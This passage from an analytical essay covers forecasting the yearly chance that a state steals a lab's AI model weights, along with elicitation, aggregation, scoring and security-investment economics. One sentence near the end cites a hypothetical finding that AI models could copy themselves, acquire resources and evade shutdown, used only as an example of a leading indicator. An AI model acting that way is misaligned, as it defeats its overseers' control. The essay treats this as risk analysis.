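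Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the estimate should depend on what the attacker will know when it acts. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. A success would kill a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which would save 900,000 of them if the attacker used that plan, or lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan it used. A standard analysis predicts plan B and puts all the protection there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it learns B will fail and tries A. Guarding only against B then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while guarding against both saves 576,000. An intelligence service can study a lab for months before acting, so analysts could make the same mistake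 with weight theft.

Ezell and colleagues are right that a forecaster can put a probability on what an attacker will do, but it is a mistake to keep using that probability after the defences change. A lab can avoid this by re-estimating the chance of an attempt and the choice of route for each security plan. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, proposes instead that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence on that basis. In the three-route example, suppose the money for the network control could instead lower the chances of success on the three routes to 6%, 5% and 4%. The attacker's best route would then have a 6% chance of success, and the chance of theft would be 4.8%, compared with 5.6% from spending the money on the network control.

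Predicting responses is harder in practice, because the lab has to guess what the attacker wants and knows. The National Research Council acknowledged that full game-theoretic models, which calculate each side's best response to the other, were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity, but it still recommended exploring them as an alternative to fixed probabilities.

### Leaving out the chance of an attempt

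Another option is to estimate only the chance that an attempt would succeed. The security team then doesn't have to guess a foreign government's intentions, and it can test part of its estimate by hiring people to attack the lab. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, two independent attempts a year are enough to push the yearly chance of theft above 8%. Managers can then ask whether they expect at least two serious attempts a year, which is easier to answer than how likely theft is. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level, which suggests that such a state could easily make two.

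But the chance of success still depends on the attacker's patience, as Brown and Cox also point out. Suppose a lab is unusually exposed for ten days a year, while it waits for a software fix. An attack has a 40% chance of success on those days and a 5% chance on the others. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds about 6% of the time, but one who waits for a bad day succeeds 40% of the time. The lab should therefore specify an attacker who can wait, and shouldn't rely on a test run in an ordinary week.

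### When the answer is very small

Multiplying several small probabilities quickly produces a reassuring number. If a lab thinks that each of the three barriers lets through only 5% of attackers, and the chance of an attempt is still 80%, the chance of theft is 0.01% a year. The lab shouldn't believe this figure, because the chance that its model of the attack is wrong is much larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. A calculation provides the probability of an event if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

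P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lab's model of the attack has a serious flaw, and that the yearly chance of theft is 5% if it does, in line with past cases. The full probability is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%, which is fifty times the model's estimate of 0.01%. Even if the model's estimate were zero, the full probability would be 0.5%. The same correction barely changes a larger estimate, moving 5.8% to 5.7%, so it matters mainly when the model's estimate is very low.

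A 10% chance of a serious flaw is a guess, but errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results had mistakes, and audits that found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets. Many such mistakes are harmless. In a theft model, the more dangerous ones may be omitting a route or treating barriers as independent when one stolen administrator account would defeat them all. Simple slips also matter, since confusing 10 gigabytes a day with 10 gigabits would turn the 200-day transfer into one of 1,600 days.

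A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If each has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the full probability of theft falls to about 0.06%. Two spreadsheets built by the same team from the same list of routes would not be independent, because both would omit the same routes. A better second check is to hire outsiders to try to remove a dummy file the size of the weights, without telling them which routes the first estimate includes.

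## Who should make the estimate, and how to combine and check the answers

Nobody at a lab knows enough to estimate every step of an attack. The engineers who run the servers know how hard it is to copy a huge file without setting off an alarm, but they can only guess whether a foreign government has told anyone to try. A former intelligence officer may have a good idea of that government's plans but not know how the servers work. A lab therefore needs several kinds of forecaster and a way to combine their answers into a number it can use.

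### What each kind of forecaster knows

| Forecaster | Knows most about | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's security engineers | Where the weights are, which controls work in practice, what the logs would catch | Knowledge of states' plans and secret methods |
| Intelligence and counterintelligence officers | Which states are trying, and how they pick targets and recruit people | Knowledge of the lab's systems, and freedom to explain their reasons |
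| AI researchers | How useful a stolen model would be, and for how long | Experience of espionage |
| Insider-threat specialists | Why employees steal, and how others catch them | Cases in which nobody caught the employee |
| Superforecasters | Base rates, and how far new evidence should move an estimate | Technical and confidential knowledge |
| AI forecasting systems | Published evidence, and many versions of a question at little cost | The lab's confidential information, and a record on thefts |

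The simplest way to use these differences is to ask each person only about the steps they know. In the four-step model of an attack, the intelligence officer would estimate the chance of an attempt, and the engineers would estimate the chances of entry, of reaching the weights and of removing them. The insider-threat specialist would estimate the chance of theft through an employee. A superforecaster could then check whether the overall probability is plausible given past cases.

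Security engineers have a conflict of interest when they estimate the risk. They may understate it because they are partly grading their own work, or overstate it to get a bigger budget. A lab can limit both problems by asking them for a probability and for facts that someone else can check, such as how many clusters are exempt from the limit on outgoing data.

AI researchers are the best source on how the models will improve, though not a perfect one. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, but superforecasters had underestimated it more. Researchers who forecast AI progress well may still have no special insight into what governments will do, such as whether China will try to steal the models. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo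 (2026) found that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an admired early scenario, had held up, while most of its political and geopolitical ones had not.

Superforecasters have the opposite profile. Their advantage is a measured record, and there is good evidence that people who were accurate in the past tend to remain so. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes forecasting skill as a stable trait. But its data came from a geopolitical tournament, where the answers became public. A skilled superforecaster who has never seen a lab's network may still have little evidence about its security.

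### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

AI labs have begun recruiting people who know how states spy. Aristedes Mahairas, who became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

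The companies hired these former officers to stop spies, but they could also help estimate how often a state will try to steal model weights, which is the part of a forecast that engineers find hardest. Their judgement alone may be no better than other people's. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of over 100 books and articles, concludes that newer forecasting methods have outperformed even highly trained intelligence analysts. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that analysts would do better if they combined forecasting methods with the structured techniques they already use. A former officer mainly gives a lab knowledge of cases that never became public.

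That knowledge is hard to use in an open estimate. People with security clearances can't share classified information with colleagues who lack them, even after leaving the agency. Suppose a former officer gives 15% when everyone else gives about 4%, and says only that she can't explain why. Her colleagues can't tell whether she knows of a real operation, knows of one that ended years ago, or just worries more than they do. Two former officers who both say 15% may be relying on the same report, in which case the second estimate adds no information.

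A forecaster can reveal a secret just by sharing a probability. If their estimate rises from 4% to 25% the morning after a government briefing, others can guess what the briefing was about.

A lab can partly remedy this in two ways. It can ask the former officer to estimate risks that involve no secrets, such as ordinary cybercrime. If those estimates are also several times higher than everyone else's, temperament probably explains much of the gap. The lab can also ask its cleared staff to work as a separate group and, if the agency concerned agrees, to report only whether they put the chance of theft above or below 8%, the level at which the sealed network is worth its cost. That answer reveals less than a percentage would, and it may be enough to make the decision.

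### Experts against generalists

The best-known comparison of the two groups on catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In the tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the two groups had done.

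They did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

They differed more on AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

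| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected far more progress than occurred in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't just cautious about technology in general. A lab therefore can't correct its forecasters by raising every estimate. It should be most suspicious of the inputs that depend on AI progress, such as how much AI will help attackers next year and how badly a state will want the newest model, and give the AI researchers more say on those.

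Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. An algorithm that predicted "no theft" every year would also have an excellent record until a theft occurred.

Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's views on long-run risks. The Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks.

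The resolved questions covered topics such as weapons, energy and AI benchmarks, so they don't show how well anyone forecasts espionage. But the results give a lab little reason to use only one of the groups. If a panel of security experts disagrees with a panel of generalists, discussion may not resolve the disagreement, and the lab should plan for that.

### The biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute later used a design closer to what a lab needs. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities or that certain safeguards were in place.

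The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It dropped back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA synthesis firms to screen their customers and orders. The generalists gave similar estimates of the effect of AI abilities.

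The forecasters were much worse at predicting when those abilities would arrive. Most of them didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Readers who had the higher figure as well as the 0.3% could see that its condition had been met years early, so they didn't need a new estimate.

A lab can use the same design to forecast theft. Suppose its forecasters give a 4% yearly chance of state theft if no AI can carry out a particular simulated intrusion by itself, and 10% if one can. If they think there is a 20% chance of such an AI appearing in time, the overall figure is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10%, or 5.2%, which is too low to justify the sealed network. If the AI appears in March, the lab can raise its estimate to 10%, which is high enough to justify the network, without assembling the panel again. The 4% and 10% might be wrong,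 but they don't depend on a forecast of the speed of AI progress, which both kinds of forecaster have predicted badly.

The fivefold increase doesn't carry over to weight theft. Biologists can discuss most of their reasons openly, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is hard to hide, whereas spies keep their methods secret and change them when a defence improves. The study also has a more direct link to theft, because one of the safeguards the experts considered was a rule that frontier models must keep their weights closed. A thief who copied the weights would get round both that rule and the lab's filters, so an estimate of biological risk "with safeguards" already depends on an assumption about theft.

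### What AI forecasters can do

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as very good human forecasters. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing test, compares them with superforecasters on questions generated automatically from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and on questions from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

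The comparison has two weaknesses. The Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to this baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a different problem. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price on questions from prediction platforms, so a system could get a very good score by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

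Live tournaments avoid the frozen baseline and give similar results. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 difference is almost certainly noise, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August.

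None of this is good evidence about weight theft. A benchmark can only score questions whose answers become known, and a theft may go undetected. A lab's confidential question has no market price to copy or improve on. It is also usually conditional, such as how likely theft is with and without a sealed network. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested this about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

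AI forecasters also share human forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander mentions that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which it went on to do.

People are already using AI to forecast rare catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the chances of disasters, including cyber disasters, every week. The models also estimate how those chances would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The dashboard helps show which news changes the estimates, but nobody will know for a long time whether the estimates are right.

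For a lab, the main attraction of AI forecasters is that they are faster and cost less than human ones. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. An AI system could estimate the chance of theft under fifty combinations of defences in an afternoon, and flag contradictions among its own answers or the human panel's. The lab should run it on machines it controls, because a good prompt would list the lab's weaknesses. If five models trained on much the same data agree, the lab should treat them as closer to one forecaster than five.

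### Running a round of estimates

Experts asked for an estimate in a meeting tend to settle on the number that the most senior or most confident person says first. Expert elicitation procedures exist largely to prevent this. A lab could run one round of elicitation with eight to twelve people in about two weeks.

A coordinator, who makes no forecast, first sends all the forecasters the same material: the exact question and its resolution criteria, the past cases, a diagram of the attack steps and a description of each security plan. Working alone, the forecasters then write down the lowest probability of theft they find plausible under each plan, then the highest, then their best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how they might be wrong before they become attached to a figure. They also estimate the chance that the judges would find a theft, and give their reasons.

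The coordinator then removes the names and sends everyone all the answers. The group discusses why the answers differ, but doesn't have to agree. Often people had different threats in mind. An engineer who wrote 1% may have thought only about hackers, while an insider-threat specialist who wrote 10% was thinking about a bribed technician. Sometimes one person knows a relevant fact that the others don't, such as that the alarm on large transfers has been off since a migration in the spring.

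After the discussion, everyone makes a second estimate in private. The coordinator combines these estimates using a rule the lab chose before anyone saw an answer. Otherwise, a manager who already favors or opposes the network can choose the rule that supports that position. The lab should keep every individual estimate with its reasons, because it will need them to check the forecasters later.

This is roughly the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It comes from conservation biology, where researchers often need estimates about species and threats on which they have little data. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* credits that field with important innovations in structured elicitation.

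The older Delphi procedure, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, keeps the experts apart. They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually until the answers stop changing. Because the experts don't meet, nobody can dominate the discussion, and people who can't meet, such as staff at rival labs, can take part. But with only written summaries, experts are slow to discover that they have read the question differently. Answers can also converge because people get tired of defending an unusual view, so agreement after several rounds is weaker evidence than it looks.

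Another problem is that some experts are much better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The coordinator knows the answers but the experts don't, and they give a range for each one. An expert gets a high weight if the true values fall inside the ranges about as often as they should and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. An expert who does badly enough gets no weight.

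Suppose expert A scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for informativeness, and expert B scores 0.02 and 2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5 for A and 0.04 for B, so A gets 93% of the weight. If A puts the chance of theft at 5% and B puts it at 13%, the weighted average is 5.6%, compared with 9% for a plain average. The sealed network's break-even point is 8%, which lies between the two averages, so the decision depends on whether the test questions were good enough to justify the weights.

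For weight theft, the test questions could ask how many days intruders typically stayed hidden in a set of investigated breaches, or what share of the lab's staff fell for last quarter's fake phishing email. Someone who knows ordinary security could answer these well and know nothing about how a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer. A lab would do better to use IDEA as its normal procedure and add the test questions mainly to identify people whose ranges are far too narrow, because people who make that mistake on one subject probably make it on others too.

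### How the answer format changes small numbers

The format of an answer can matter more than what people know. In a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's original report on the Persuasion Tournament, 912 college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, the Institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance, after showing them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median was 1 in 15 million.

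The first answer is 750,000 times the second. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them had the effect. Percentages probably draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, but a list containing lightning and presidents may pull them just as strongly towards very small numbers, so the result doesn't show that the smaller figure is right. Experienced forecasters may also be less susceptible than the public. An Institute employee, replying to comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected so, but nobody had tested the tournament's participants. More generally, Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, acknowledged in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how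 to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

The yearly chance of a state stealing a lab's weights is probably several per cent. People have more practice estimating chances of that size, so the distortion should be much smaller. It could still be serious for the rarer components, such as theft by criminals or collusion between two employees. If a lab collects estimates through an online form with a slider that moves in steps of 1%, anyone who believes the chance is 0.3% has to enter either zero or 1%, which is more than three times their real estimate.

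The way a question treats time also affects the answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in the form "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others in the form "what is the chance within 25 years?" The two forms are logically equivalent, but respondents gave different forecasts depending on the form, and there is no clear guidance on which is more accurate.

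Leaving out numbers makes an estimate easier to misread. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that readers came closer to the sender's intended meaning when they got probabilities as numbers, with or without words, than when they got only words. Numbers also helped them tell low probabilities from high ones.

A lab can ask for each small probability both as a percentage and as a "1 in N" chance, perhaps a day apart. Someone who answers "2%" and then "1 in 1,000" doesn't yet have an estimate, and should think about which answer they would bet on. Comparisons across the whole range of probabilities also help, including some near the likely answer, such as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty.

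### Combining five forecasts

Suppose the second round produces five estimates of the yearly chance of theft: 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The three common ways to combine them are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The mean is their sum divided by five, and the median is the middle estimate. The geometric mean of odds turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

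| Method | All five forecasts | If the 1% becomes 0.001% | If the 40% becomes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 11.4% | 19.6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

The mean is the right answer if the lab thinks one of the five is correct and has no idea which. It gives weight to a lone warning, which is valuable if the person who said 40% is the only one who has seen the intelligence or the broken alarm. But that person's estimate contributes 8 of the 11.6 percentage points, so the mean is also the method whose result one alarmist can most easily raise.

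The median limits how much any single extreme answer can change the result. The Persuasion Tournament offers some support for using it, since the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. But the median ignores how extreme an answer is. If the person at 40% discovered a theft in progress and changed their answer to 99%, the median would still be 5%.

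The geometric mean of odds treats the difference between 1% and 2% as about as important as the difference between 10% and 20%, which is sensible for rare events. It also gives the same result whether the lab combines the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. If a warning doubles everyone's odds, the combined 5.7% becomes 10.8% in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 20.8% if the lab combines before the warning and 18.1% if it combines after. The weakness of the geometric mean is that one overconfident estimate near zero can pull the result down, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, had to leave out the participants who had put the risk of extinction at exactly zero.

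In this example, the mean is above the 8% break-even point for the sealed network, while the median and the geometric mean are below it, so the choice of formula would determine whether the lab spends $40 million. Before choosing, the lab should ask the person who said 40% to explain their estimate. If they know a fact that the others don't, the others should hear it and estimate again. Otherwise, if they just feel more strongly, the median or the geometric mean is the better guide.

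All three methods can also give estimates that are too low when forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 3%. One learns that a spy service has approached an employee, and the other learns that the logs have a gap. If each fact doubles the odds, both forecasters will say about 5.8%, so any average will be 5.8% too. Someone who knew both facts, and had reason to think them independent, would quadruple the odds and say 11%. No formula can recover the 11% unless the forecasters tell each other what they know, which is a good reason to spend more effort on discussion than on choosing a formula.

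Adding more forecasters helps only if they are good. Wilson found that the ten best bots roughly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

### Why a track record takes so long

For common events, a lab could learn which of its forecasters to trust by comparing their past forecasts with what happened, though even that takes longer than people expect. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) considers events with a true probability of 50% and a forecaster who is always off by ten percentage points. This forecaster has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probability over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

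Rare events are harder. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of a long series of independent events, and the true chance is 3%. The lab starts with no view about which figure is right, and wants the record to favour 3% by 20 to 1. Each event that happens triples the odds in favour of 3%. Each one that doesn't happen reduces them by about 2%, since 0.97/0.99 is 0.98. The average gain per question, measured in logarithms so that the gains add up, is

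0.03 × ln(3) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.013.

The target is ln(20), or about 3.0, so the lab needs about 230 questions. It should expect about seven of the events to happen. There is an 18% chance that four or fewer will happen, in which case the record will favour the wrong figure.

If forecasters answered one question a year about each of four labs, they would need more than 57 years to answer 230 questions. The wait would be even longer in practice because the thefts wouldn't be independent and some would stay hidden.

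For rare events, a lab should use a logarithmic score rather than the usual Brier score, because it penalizes people much more for treating "unlikely" as "impossible". The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If a theft happens, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.980, and one who said 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is hardly any worse. The logarithmic penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same two forecasters get 4.6 and 9.2.

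### Faster checks

A lab can check estimates for contradictions on the day it collects them, without waiting to see what happens. For example, a forecaster's five-year probability for an event can't be lower than their one-year probability, and the chance of theft by a state can't exceed the chance of theft by anyone. Passing these checks is only a minimum, since consistent estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

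A lab can also track leading indicators, events that are more common than theft and become more likely when one is under way or coming. Spies posing as job applicants are one candidate. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its shares were listed, said people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there and that it expected more. Suppose forecasters think a lab would catch a state-backed applicant in 60% of years with a theft and 20% of years without one. Catching one would then triple the odds of a theft that year, raising an estimate of 5% to about 14%. But the 60% and the 20% are also guesses, and nobody can check the first without a set of known thefts. A lab that gets better at screening will also catch more of these applicants, so better security would look like a growing threat.

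A lab will learn very little from an indicator unless it is reasonably likely to occur. Karger gives an example from a later project on AI risk. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the danger tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if a body such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from waiting for it.

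A lab could also ask its forecasters related questions that resolve within months, such as whether any frontier lab will disclose a breach of its internal network by June, or whether the US government will publicly blame a state for an intrusion at an AI company this year. But skill on these questions may be weak evidence of skill on the long-term one. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that good proxies for extreme risks are hard to find. In a later project, 22 people whose estimates of AI risk were about 25 percentage points apart each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours looking for nearer-term questions that would settle their disagreement. The best question they found would have been expected to close only about one point of the gap.

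The most useful substitute is probably to have forecasters predict the results of security tests. Before hiring a red team, a group paid to attack the lab, the lab asks each forecaster for the chance that the team will get a dummy file the size of the weights out of the network within four weeks. The result arrives in a month and bears directly on three of the four steps of an attack. The true chances may also be well above 3%, in which case large errors will show up quickly. If a forecaster gives the red team a 10% chance in each of five independent tests and it succeeds in four, the forecaster was either wrong or very unlucky, because four or more successes would happen less than once in 2,000 times if the chance were really 10%.

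Red teams can't blackmail an engineer or spend two years inside a supplier, and the law and their contract rule out much of what an intelligence service would try. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that a state would fail. Their tests also don't measure how often a state will try, so even a forecaster who predicts every test correctly has shown no skill at estimating that, which is the first step.

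## Turning the estimate into a decision

Once a lab has estimated the probability of theft, it can compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. The usual measure of the risk is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If a state has a 10% chance per year of stealing a lab's weights and the theft would do $10 billion of harm, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The actual harm in any year would be either nothing or $10 billion, but the expected loss is in dollars per year, so the lab can compare it with its security budget.

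The harm can be even harder to estimate than the probability. A lab can partly get round this by calculating a measure's break-even loss, the harm above which the measure is worth its cost:

break-even loss = yearly cost ÷ (chance of theft without the measure − chance with it)

Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. It pays for itself if a theft would do more than $200 million ÷ 0.06, or about $3.3 billion, of harm. Managers who can't agree whether a theft would cost $8 billion or $40 billion can still agree to buy it. If the measure cuts the chance by only one percentage point, the break-even loss is $20 billion, and the same managers would have to settle their disagreement first. (These figures and those in the later examples are illustrations.)

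| Chance without the measure | Chance with it | Reduction in points | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 | $3.3 billion |
| 30% | 24% | 6 | $3.3 billion |
| 10% | 9% | 1 | $20 billion |
| 30% | 29% | 1 | $20 billion |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 | $33 billion |

Whether to buy a security measure depends more on how much it lowers the chance of theft than on how high that chance already is. Even a 30% chance of theft does not justify buying a measure that only lowers it to 29%. The starting chance still matters because it limits how much risk a measure can remove. A measure that prevents 60% of thefts lowers a 10% chance by 6 percentage points but a 1% chance by only 0.6.

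*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) reached the same conclusion about companies in general. It gives the example of a firm trying to sell a business unit, where so many people may know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much, even though the secret is very likely to leak.

### Costs and harms outside the security budget

The $200 million covers only equipment and staff. Suppose the measure also wastes $100 million of researchers' time and delays releases, losing another $100 million in profit, each year. The total cost is then $400 million a year, and the break-even loss doubles to $6.7 billion.

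After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Energy expanded security at the sites that hold nuclear weapons and their materials. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) reports that costs rose at an unsustainable rate for years, and that the new requirements made much of the sites' main work far more burdensome. A lab should therefore ask its researchers, as well as its security team, how much a measure would cost and how much it would hinder research. It should also count side benefits, such as better protection for its training methods.

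Most of the harm from a theft may fall on people outside the lab. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion in lost business, lawsuits and repairs, and would cost everyone else $8 billion through hacking and other misuse. Cutting the chance of theft by six percentage points would prevent an average of $600 million of harm a year, which is more than the measure's full $400 million cost. But only $120 million of that harm would fall on the lab, so a lab that counted only its own losses would reject the measure even though society would gain from it.

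The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes this problem as "rational underinvestment," in which a company that ignores harm to outsiders spends too little on security even though it judges its own interests correctly. In the example, a government could close the gap by paying the lab $280 million a year, and the public would get $480 million of protection in return.

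Partnerships in which governments and labs jointly invest in security have support among specialists. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks them sixth for importance among its priorities, which more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped to rank. Some of the report's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs, and they disclose that it could profit from such partnerships. The economic argument for the partnerships doesn't depend on the contributors' opinion, though.

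The $8 billion figure depends partly on a forecast of rare events. If 99% of thefts would do $1 billion of harm to outsiders and 1% would do $700 billion, the average is about $8 billion, and $7 billion of that comes from the 1%. A lab that left out the $700 billion case because it seemed unlikely would estimate the average harm to outsiders at about $1 billion, an eighth of what it should be.

### The 37% rule

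Gordon and Loeb concluded that, in two broad families of cases, a company should spend no more than 1/e (about 37%) of an expected loss on preventing it.

The model calculates the expected loss by multiplying the loss from a breach, the chance of an attack and the chance that the attack succeeds. Spending on security lowers the chance of success, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

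In one of the two families, each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. If E is the original expected loss, the expected loss after spending z is E × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is ln(kE)/k, which is ln(kE)/(kE) as a share of E. That share peaks at 1/e, when kE equals e. It is smaller when security is more effective than this, because the company needs less of it, and when security is less effective, because the company gets too little for its money to justify spending as much.

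If the expected loss is $1 billion, the limit is $368 million. Spending that much in the most expensive case would cut a lab's chance of theft from 10% to 3.7%. In many other cases, the best amount to spend is much lower.

Mathematicians later extended the result to many other cases, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes. It holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that the best amount to spend could reach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions, and almost 100% if he relaxed one technical condition. In his examples, a finite amount of spending removes the risk entirely, so it can be worth spending enough to eliminate it.

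A sealed network can have the same property. Closing nine of ten outside connections may do little if an attacker can use the tenth, so the last part of the budget may prevent the most thefts. The network also has large fixed costs, which Gordon and Loeb assume are zero. They note that a fixed cost raises the limit by that cost divided by the expected loss. If the lab had to spend $200 million on a building before it could reduce the risk at all, the limit in the example would rise from 37% to 57%.

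The model also counts only the company's own loss and leaves out harm to outsiders. If the company's loss is $2 billion and the chance of theft is 10%, the spending limit falls from $368 million to $74 million. Gordon and Loeb exclude national assets and catastrophic losses because they assume a company that cares only about its average loss. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe.

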